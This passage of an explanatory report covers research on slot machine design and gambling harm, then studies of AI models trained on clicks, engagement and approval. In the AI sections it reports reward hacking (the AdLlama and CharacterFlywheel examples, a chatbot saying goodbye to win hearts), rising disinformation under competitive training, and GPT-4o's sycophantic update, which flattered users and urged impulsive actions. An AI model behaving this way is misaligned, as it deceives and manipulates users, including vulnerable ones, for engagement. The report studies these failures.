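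Near misses may also make people play for longer, which matters more for harm, but the evidence is weak. In an often-cited experiment from 2001, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then stopped all wins and counted how many more times people played. The 30% group played an average of 10.3 more spins after the wins stopped, compared with 5.9 and 6.7 in the other groups. Variation within each group was larger than its average, so a few persistent players could have produced the difference. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still repeats the claim that near misses on 30% of spins prolong play.

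Pisklak and colleagues found a more basic flaw in another well-known experiment, from 2003. Its designers had placed a near miss before every win, so players had a good reason to continue after a near miss, because the next spin had a 75% chance of winning.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with 296 students. Each play cost 5 cents, and a win paid 40 cents. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. The program replaced them with near misses for some students and with obvious losses for others. Among the 178 students who got that far, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they continued. Experiments with pigeons also found no significant difference.

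Near misses may still affect persistence despite these results. In the first phase, the students' game paid back an average of about 8 cents for every 5 cents staked, which no casino would offer. The researchers also questioned the method. In a further experiment, pigeons learned to associate a colored light with food, but seeing the light more often did not keep them pecking for longer after the food stopped. If the test could not detect the effect of such a strong signal, it might also fail to detect the effect of near misses.

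Other behavioral tests also suggest that near misses may not keep people gambling. In *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, Stange and Dixon (2020) had 138 people choose between keeping their winnings and risking them all on another scratch card. Near misses increased the urge to gamble but not how many people bought another card. A study of 36 casino customers at electronic roulette terminals found no effect on time spent or number of bets. Near misses probably affect people's mood and their next bet more than how long they play. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* (2019), Pisklak stressed that casinos have many other effective ways to keep people gambling.

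### Losses disguised as wins

Video slot machines let a player bet on many lines at once, each a different path across the symbols. Suppose someone bets one credit on each of 20 lines, and a single line pays 5 credits. The player has lost 15 credits, but the machine still flashes the matching symbols, plays winning sounds and counts up the 5 credits. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

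For *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues used a freedom of information request to get the design documents for the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, then analyzed all 259,440,000 possible results. The table shows how the results change as a player bets on more lines.

| Lines | Wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
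|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 9 | 12.2% | 13.7% | 74.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A slot machine plays its winning sounds after about one spin in 20 when the player bets on one line, and after about one spin in three when the player bets on 15. With 15 lines, more than half of the spins followed by winning sounds lose the player money. Players usually choose the maximum number of lines, according to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*.

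Dixon and colleagues also measured how 40 students with almost no experience of slot machines reacted to the game. The students bet $3.75 a spin on 15 lines while sensors recorded changes in sweat on their fingers, a sign of arousal. Their sweat response was about as strong after losses disguised as wins as after real wins, and weaker after ordinary losses. Their heart rates, however, slowed most after real wins.

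The researchers gave the students $200 to play with and let them take home at most $20 of winnings. Dixon and colleagues did not test whether the extra arousal made anyone gamble longer.

A later experiment isolated the effect of sound. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, had people play one version of a simulated game with the usual winning sounds and another with negative sounds after every loss, including losses disguised as wins. With negative sounds, players' pauses after disguised losses became more like their pauses after ordinary losses, and players gave lower estimates of how often they had won. This is good evidence that the winning sounds mislead people, and that a designer could correct the impression without changing the odds. Some designers understood the effect. Nathan Leland of the manufacturer Silicon Gaming told Schüll that "positive reinforcement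 hides loss".

### Speed of play

Slot machine players spin about once every 3 to 6 seconds. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed nine experiments. In most of them, players preferred faster games or found them more exciting, but the effects on behavior were inconsistent. The table shows five of the experiments.

| Seconds per spin | Participants | Result |
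|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 15 people with a gambling problem and 15 without, in Denmark | At 2 seconds, 60% of those with a problem and 6.7% of the others played until told to stop |
| 2 or 10 | 10 people seeking treatment in Spain | 56 games at the faster speed, 39 at the slower |
| 3.5 or 5 | 24 gamblers in an Australian laboratory | More games at the faster speed, but no significant difference in spending |
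| 3.5 or 5 | 779 gamblers in Australian venues | No significant difference in time, number of bets or money lost |
| 5 or 15 | 43 gamblers without a problem, in Canada | More games at the faster speed, but no significant difference in time or money spent |

The Danish result is striking, but the 60% is only nine of 15 people, and participants with a gambling problem also played longer than the others at the slower speed. In the Canadian experiment, people who played the faster game also underestimated how many games they had played.

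The experiment in Australian venues was by far the largest of the five and the closest to ordinary gambling. If its participants had played without a break, the faster machines would have taken 43% more bets an hour. But the actual number of bets hardly changed, probably because people pause, talk, order drinks and watch the reels. The hourly losses calculated earlier therefore apply only to nonstop play, which is closer to what Mollie and Patsy described than to a typical visit. The experiment also compared only two fairly similar speeds, so it can't show what effect a much slower machine would have. Britain now requires online slots to take at least 2.5 seconds per spin.

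More recent work offers a possible mechanism. In an experiment described in Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020), 50 regular gamblers without a gambling problem played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. They had to hold back a response whenever a certain color appeared, and were significantly worse at this at the faster speeds. A person who finds it harder to hold back a button press might also find it harder to stop gambling, but the two are not the same. The simulator had only three reels and one line, and the paper on the experiment, *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, acknowledges that the simulator lacked features such as bonus rounds.

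The design features that researchers can measure explain only a small part of the differences in how much people gamble. In a 2022 analysis of more than 40,000 online casino customers, Auer and Griffiths found that eight such features together accounted for 7.7% of the variation in the number of bets. *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on another feature, the choice of visual themes, with 990 online slot players. Those who could switch between four themes did not play longer than those who had only one.

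The 7.7% figure is a reason to doubt that any one of these features controls players' behavior, but it does not measure the effect of slot machines as a whole. A feature that nearly every game shares, such as instant results, can't explain why people bet more on one game than on another. An average over 40,000 customers can also hide a large effect on a few of them.

### How researchers measure harm

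Many surveys use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire that Ferris and Wynne published in 2001. It has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose or gone back another day to win back their losses. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so the maximum is 27. A score of 0 means no risk, 1–2 low risk, 3–7 moderate risk and 8 or more problem gambling.

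The total score doesn't show how severe each problem is. A person who answers "sometimes" to all nine questions scores 9 and counts as a problem gambler. Another who almost always bets more than they can afford and almost always chases losses, but answers "never" to everything else, scores 6 and does not. Cut-offs also leave out people with milder problems. Wardle and colleagues report that a substantial share of gambling harm falls on people who don't meet the criteria for a gambling disorder. These harms include debt, lost jobs, broken relationships and a higher risk of suicide, and many also affect families.

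The commission estimated that gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults and 26.4% of adolescents who use online casino or slot products. The figures for sports betting were 8.9% and 16.3%. These estimates are based on *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, a systematic review by Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024), and do not separate slots from other online casino games. Wardle and colleagues think survey estimates are probably too low.

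*Research priorities in gambling* gives an international rate of problem gambling of 1.41% among all adults. The commission estimates that 46.2% of adults gambled in the past year, so the rate among gamblers is about 3%. By that measure, gambling problems are about five times as common among online casino and slot players as among gamblers in general. Many of the online players also gamble in other ways, so the online products may not be the cause.

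Another measure is the share of revenue that comes from people with gambling problems. *Harrigan presentation to the 2010 NH Gambling Commission* (Harrigan, 2010) put it at 60% for slot machines in Ontario. He does not explain in the slides how he got this figure, so it is weak evidence, but a share of that size is plausible. Suppose 5 out of 100 players have a gambling problem and lose £2,000 a year each, while the other 95 lose £100 each. The five would provide £10,000 of the £19,500 total, or 51%.

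The real share of losses that comes from people with gambling problems is hard to estimate, because people have to recall how much they lost and the estimate depends on which score counts as a problem. Operators have exact records of losses for customers with accounts, but those records don't show who has lost control. A high share also can't show that the machines caused the problems, since heavy losses are part of what defines a gambling problem. It does create a conflict of interest, because the operator in the example would lose half its income if those five people stopped.

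### Do the machines create problems or attract people who have them?

People with gambling problems are more likely than others to have mood disorders, anxiety disorders, or alcohol or drug dependence, according to earlier reviews cited in *The Reciprocal Association between Problem Gambling and Mental Health Symptoms/Substance Use*. Some of them probably had these conditions first and turned to gambling for relief. Harris and Griffiths found repeated evidence that fast games appeal particularly to people who already have a gambling problem. Both findings suggest that slot players have a high rate of problems partly because of who chooses to play.

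The machines could still make those problems worse. Harris and Griffiths describe a theory that fast, continuous play absorbs people in a way that relieves distress, and that this relief encourages more gambling. If so, a depressed person might choose a slot machine because it is absorbing, lose more money than they would have on a weekly lottery ticket, and become more depressed. The person's depression and the machine's design would then both contribute to the harm, and a survey taken at one point in time could not separate their effects.

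Experiments avoid the selection problem by controlling which features people encounter. They show that near misses can raise the next bet, that sounds can make losses seem like wins, and that speed can weaken self-control in people with no gambling problem. But these effects lasted minutes, and no experiment has followed people long enough to see whether these effects lead to a disorder. Researchers also often exclude the people most at risk. Newall and colleagues, for example, left out anyone who scored above 7 on the severity index, to protect them.

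A change that affects every slot machine in a country would be a better test of lasting harm. If the machines only attract people who already have gambling problems, removing the machines should send those people to other forms of gambling and leave the total amount of problem gambling about the same. If the machines also create or worsen gambling problems, the total should fall.

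## Advertisements written by models trained on clicks

Advertising provides the clearest documented case of a generative model trained on engagement. Advertisers on Facebook were already comparing the click rates of alternative ad texts before Meta, which owns Facebook, offered them a language model. Meta used the results to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' texts to attract more clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the training and a ten-week test on live ads.

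### Training AdLlama

Meta's tool for buying ads has a feature called Text Generation, which proposes new versions of text that an advertiser types. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. Each ad can carry up to five texts, and Facebook's delivery system favors the ones that perform best. The first model behind the feature, released in November 2023, was a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to imitate sample rewrites. The samples followed instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question", but did not include information about which ads people clicked.

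The click data came from an older tool, in which advertisers entered several texts they had written for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a difference in click rates to the text. They kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, in each of which one text drew more clicks than the other.

These pairs trained a reward model, which gives every text a score, r. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. The chance that text A beats text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

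P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but the resulting model was worse at ordering similar texts, which is necessary for choosing among versions of one ad.

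On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Part of the shortfall comes from chance variation in clicks. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so two equally good texts could easily finish 15% apart. No model could predict the winner of such a pair, so the 57% probably understates how well the scores track the true click rates.

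In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model wrote new ads and the reward model scored them. Training aimed to maximize the average of:

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

In this formula, x is the prompt containing the advertiser's text and y is the new version. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different texts have drifted from those of the imitation model it started as. The researchers choose β and α, which set the size of the penalties for drift and extra length. Suppose a new style of ad raises the reward model's score by 0.5 but increases each penalty by 0.3. The total falls by 0.1, so training discourages the style.

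The drift penalty is useful because the reward model learned from ads that people wrote, and its scores become less reliable as the generated ads become less like those. The length penalty counters a tendency toward longer and longer ads. Nothing in the objective, including these penalties, measures whether an ad is true or whether the product suits the person who clicks.

The penalties did not fully prevent the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. As training went on, the scores kept rising while some texts became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version from partway through training, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human ratings. They also ran only one round of training, on past data, so AdLlama was not yet being retrained repeatedly on clicks on its own ads.

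### The ten-week test

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to an improved imitation model that was not trained on clicks. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), about 3.3% compared with about 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand views.

The estimate is imprecise. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Without adjustment for the advertisers' earlier results and other characteristics, the click rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%.

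Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, but they did not create significantly more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the click result harder to interpret, because they gave Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from. Some of the extra clicks may have come from that selection and not from better writing.

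Both groups had an AI model, so the test does not show whether AI ads outperform human ones. It also does not show whether advertisers sold more. Meta used clicks as a stand-in for purchases because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

### Leaving the generator alone

Meta's 2026 workflow, which Lee and colleagues used for their marketing emails, leaves the language model unchanged and guides its writing with a ranking model. The language model writes five versions of a human-written text, and the ranking model ranks them. Given this ranking, the language model writes a critique of what separates the top versions from the bottom ones, then uses it to write five more. The ranking model ranks all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer. The process is repeated many times to produce candidates for a live test.

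The live test uses Thompson sampling, a form of adaptive testing. In the first batch, every email goes to an equal share of recipients. The system then estimates a range of plausible open rates for each email, calculates the probability that each has the highest rate, and divides the next batch in proportion to those probabilities. An email with few opens so far still goes to some recipients if its true open rate remains uncertain.

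In the main experiment, the best AI email beat the best human one by 45.1%, but there were 40 AI emails and only 10 human ones. Even if the two groups were equally good, an AI email would come first 80% of the time. Group size is a weaker explanation for the size of the lead. If open rates are normally distributed, the best of 40 emails is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of 10. With a standard deviation of a fifth of the mean open rate, the best email from the larger group would lead by about 9%. A realistic spread would not bring that lead near 45%, so the best AI emails probably had an advantage beyond their numbers.

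At least half of the AI emails did not beat the average human email. Only 22 of the 50 emails did, and humans wrote at least two of those. The workflow succeeded because it produced a few exceptional emails and identified them.

It took the live test to find the six AI emails that beat the best human one. The ranking model had placed the eventual winner 19th, and its top choice finished 43rd. None of the six was in the model's top ten, but five were in its top 30. In a simulation based on these results, Thompson sampling reduced the opens lost to weaker emails by about 65% compared with splitting traffic equally, but it made almost no difference to the chance of finding an email that beat the best human one.

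The main experiment counted opens, and the paper reports no purchases. Like clicks, opens come closer to measuring wanting than liking.

Live testing can also raise engagement without generating any content. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses Thompson sampling to choose preview images for short videos. The system picks from a handful of frames in each video, which limits how enticing the preview can be in a way that doesn't apply to a language model that can keep writing new emails.

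### From text to images and video

Other companies have applied click data to images. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a reward model that correctly identified which of two ad images drew more clicks in 58.2% of cases, close to the accuracy of Meta's model for text. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, a project involving the Chinese online retailer JD.com, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit existing ad images instead of generating new ones. They argue that earlier training methods penalized everything in an unpopular image, including details that had attracted clicks. Their model compares the details of images with very different click rates and suggests specific changes.

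*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song et al., 2026) describes a ByteDance system that makes video ads for TikTok. Its planning model, which can process text and images, reviews the product information and the advertiser's existing footage. It then chooses from more than a dozen strategies, such as replacing the music, remixing clips or generating new footage in the style of a successful ad, and writes a detailed plan. The video generator Seedance 2.0 and editing software carry out the plan. The planning model is trained on click data, while the video generator stays the same.

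Ordinary click rates would mislead the system, because TikTok shows some ads more often than others and to different people. For a fairer comparison, ByteDance reserves some traffic to show 12 videos it made for one product at random, and uses a video's result only after at least 1,000 views. The most and least clicked videos in each group form a training pair. A reward model trained on a million such pairs picked the more clicked video in a new pair 60.85% of the time. Pairs chosen from the extremes should be easier to tell apart than Meta's, so the higher accuracy doesn't establish that clicks on video are more predictable.

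A video can draw clicks and still contain visual glitches or clickbait, so Bu and colleagues trained a second reward model to judge quality, using 9,000 pairs of videos for which three human annotators agreed on the better one. The model matched human judgments on 69.5% of new pairs, but it picked the more-clicked video only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Judged quality was thus a poor guide to clicks, although the model makes mistakes and many of the videos may already have been good enough that differences in quality had little effect on clicks.

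The researchers then trained the planner on each reward separately and on both together. The table shows how often the resulting videos beat those of the starting model, according to each reward model.

| Reward used in training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| Quality only | 50.78% | 60.24% |
| Both | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Training on clicks alone barely improved judged quality. Adding the quality reward produced clearly better videos, with a loss of only half a percentage point on predicted clicks. The win rates come from the same reward models used in training, so they probably overstate the real improvement.

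In live tests, training on both rewards raised the click rate by 2.72% over the starting model. The share of clicks that led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted also rose, by 2.63%. This is evidence that the system did not simply learn clickbait, since people who feel misled would tend to leave without buying. The starting model had already raised the click rate by 3.48% over ByteDance's older, largely manual process, so more than half of the total gain came before any training on clicks. Bu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

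### Video generators and watch time

No published system appears to train a video generator itself on watch time. *Video Generation Models* (October 2026), a survey of how developers refine these models after initial training, describes rewards for visual quality, natural motion, fidelity to the prompt and consistent characters. *NextAds* (2026) proposes generating personalized video ads at the moment of viewing and revising them as people respond, but it is a concept, not a working product.

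Kuaishou's advertising system comes closest. Cheng and colleagues explain that watch time helps train the recommender that predicts a person's interests. The agents that plan the video learn from clicks and other responses, and from ranking models' predictions. Those predictions might partly reflect watch time, but the paper doesn't specify. The agents use finished text-to-video models as tools, much as ByteDance's planner does.

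Cost is a likely reason for training the planner instead of the generator. Kuaishou's agents take about three minutes to make a video, while the recommender predicts an interest in a tenth of a second. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and each one needs either an audience or a reliable prediction of how an audience would respond. These obstacles could shrink quickly, and a company might already be training a generator on watch time without having published the work.

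### What else changes when a model learns to win

Neither of Meta's studies reports whether its click-tuned texts were less accurate than the alternatives. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested for that kind of side effect in a simulation. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

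OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters. Each character read two messages about the same subject and chose the one it preferred. One training method taught each model to imitate the messages that most characters preferred. Another also taught it to predict the characters' comments. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages against the source material for false claims and other harmful content.

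The best-known result concerns Qwen's social media posts, where a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the original, which is 7.5 points above an even split. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. In one example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

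Llama's disinformation rate fell instead, from 7.78% to 5.53%, while the same training improved its win rate by 2.4 points. El and Zou report an average increase of 71.1% across both models and both training methods, but Qwen's low starting point heavily influences that average. With the second method, the average share of posts containing disinformation rose only from 4.72% to 5.16%.

| Model and task | Type of harmful content | Before training | After training |
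|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, elections | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The table shows the results of the method that included the characters' comments. Most of the changes are small. The test set for each task had 1,024 items, so Llama wrote about three more misleading sales pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 misleading posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, which suggests a real tendency even though several of the increases are weak.

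The paper's abstract lists a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote figure comes from a Llama model and the other two come from a Qwen model, so the trade-off is less clear-cut in the results than in the abstract.

A plausible mechanism is that an invented detail could make a message more appealing, and the characters could not check it because they saw the messages but not the source material. People scrolling through a real feed rarely check either, but they can read replies, recognize an unreliable account and stop following it. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They did not run a similar test for social media posts, so the 7.5% gain there reflects only GPT-4o mini's preferences.

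### AI-written posts on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, November 2026) provides evidence about real audiences on the professional network LinkedIn. The researchers collected about 1.4 million posts and analyzed the 995,629 that had at least 50 words. They used the detector EditLens to score each post from 0 to 1 by how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it. They then compared posts by the same author to remove differences between authors, such as fame.

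A post with an AI score 0.1 higher than the author's other posts received 1.5% more reactions and comments. The difference is modest, since moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI scores would correspond to about 2.7% more engagement.

Ordinary features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of the association. Length explained 59.9%, because posts with higher AI scores were longer, and longer posts got more responses. Fewer links explained another 34.0%. Requests for engagement, such as comments or shares, explained only 4.8%, although the heaviest AI users asked for comments in 3.4% of their posts and the lightest users in 1.0%.

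Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Engagement per post rose 5.6% for those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1, and fell 6.4% for those whose scores fell by at least 0.1. An author who notices that posts written with AI get more engagement has a reason to keep using it, even if nobody has trained the AI on clicks. People can then do some of the selecting that a reward model does in Meta's system.

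The study can't establish that AI caused the increase. People may use AI for the posts they care about most and also put more effort into those posts in other ways. The detector also misclassified 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT's release as AI-generated. Wu and colleagues did not check whether the posts were true, so their results neither confirm nor contradict El and Zou's finding about disinformation. They do show that a post can gain engagement because of its length.

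### Why these studies can't detect compulsive use

None of these studies measured compulsive use. They counted clicks, opens, purchases, reactions and comments, or recorded the choices of simulated readers. AdLlama's test could not have detected an effect on compulsive use even if Meta had surveyed Facebook's users, because Meta randomized advertisers rather than users, and the same person could see ads from both groups on the same day. To test for compulsive use, a platform would have to randomize its users, show some of them only click-tuned ads for several weeks, and ask everyone whether they had spent more time or money than they intended.

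A more effective ad might even shorten a person's time on the platform while increasing how much money they spend, because clicking an ad often takes them out of the feed and into a shop.

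## Chatbots trained to keep users talking

A chatbot conversation is media generated for one person. That person responds to reply after reply, whereas they might click an ad only once. A company can use those responses to train the chatbot on engagement, such as whether the user sends another message, or on approval, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. It can also give finished models to random groups of users and keep the one that brings the most people back. Tests at Chai, Meta and OpenAI suggest that these methods can favor different chatbot behavior.

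### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. By 2023 it had millions of daily users, and its records showed which replies people had answered. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used those records to train a reward model without paying anyone to label the data:

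1. They labeled each chatbot reply by what happened next. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would count as engaging and the last two would not.
2. They trained a small language model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four candidate replies.
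4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

Chai had tuned its chatbot on novels. To lengthen conversations, it used best-of-N selection, which picks one of several candidate replies without changing the chatbot itself. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6% but took four times the computing power. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

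The label is crude because it counts the chatbot's last two replies as failures whatever the user's reason for leaving. Some people leave because dinner is ready, and the errors this causes are mostly random and average out over millions of examples. But people also leave because the chatbot has cheered them up. This causes a systematic error, which trains the reward model to give a reply a lower score if it tends to leave people satisfied enough to stop.

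The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and an increase of more than 30% in retention, the share of new users still using the app 30 days after their first conversation. The two figures come from different tests. In the 30-day experiment, Irvine and colleagues tested a chatbot with each of three reward models against the same chatbot without one. Two of the reward models used another automatic label, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

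| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model trained only to keep conversations going produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. The model that avoided replies people rejected barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many extra users as the first. A company that wants customers to return therefore has some reason to care about satisfaction as well as length. The percentages are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would have stayed anyway, the best model would have kept 13. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether those extra users were glad they stayed.

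Chai used similar measures in a later paper on combining several chat models. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compares them by retention and by the average time each visiting user spends.

### Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed account of a competing product, Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, which Meta developed with the explicit goal of increasing engagement. After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each of eight new versions against the previous one for a week. Seven increased both how often people used the characters and how much they used them. The largest gains were 8.8% in frequency and 19.4% in amount.

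Meta's main reward model learned from trained annotators, who read pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also built models of user behavior, including one that predicted whether a person would answer within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label. It decided that these models were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on that signal would learn to flatter. Meta used the predictions only to help choose good replies for the chatbot to imitate.

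The failure of the twelfth version was another reason for this limit. Meta's reward model for user conversations rated that version's replies better than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but usage fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that this version had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Meta's engineers had the same problem with AdLlama.

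Some of the increase in use came from new features. One version could send a picture without being asked whenever the model predicted that it would enrich the conversation. People used the characters 2.1% more often than with the previous version, though other changes contributed. The team also tracked safety, tone and how well characters followed their instructions. The share of replies that broke those instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The paper reports no measure of loneliness, lost sleep or unwanted use.

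### Training on approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a different team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots on approval from real users. Users of the Meta AI assistant can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict those hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then gave each user one of three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the hearts had in training.

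With the heaviest weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A lighter weight produced 9.7% more hearts and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone probably matters more than a correct answer.

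The chatbot also began to end conversations. People often give a heart as they leave, so goodbye replies were twice as likely as an average reply to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

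Chai's continuation label would have counted many of those goodbyes as failures. Approval and engagement can therefore push a chatbot in opposite directions. Han and colleagues did find that people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the assistant in their second week, but this may only mean that people who like the product do both.

### The GPT-4o update

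In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses favored pleasing people over honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. According to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much each one contributed.

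OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy that could block a launch. It released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

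*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, points to a possible role for return visits. It reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four unnamed employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return each day. An unnamed member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

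OpenAI's account confirms the favorable test and the testers' doubts, and it lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure, but it does not give the return rate for this update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. But the claim that more people returned to HH depends on what the four employees said.

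If they are right, OpenAI used two kinds of user feedback on the same model. It used ratings to help shape the model's behavior during training, then counted return visits in a candidate's favor when choosing among finished versions. Choosing among a few candidates changes a model much less than thousands of training steps do, but it can still select for any trait that brings people back, including one that nobody intended to reward. The chosen model then becomes the starting point for the next update.

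The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, one of the updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The count covers ChatGPT in general, not just HH, which was available for only a few days. It also doesn't measure how many of these crises would have happened without a chatbot.

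### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account a few days later, it said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgment of expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

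These rules address OpenAI's bad decision in April, when it gave favorable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. People at OpenAI still have to judge when a chatbot's personality is bad enough to stop a launch.

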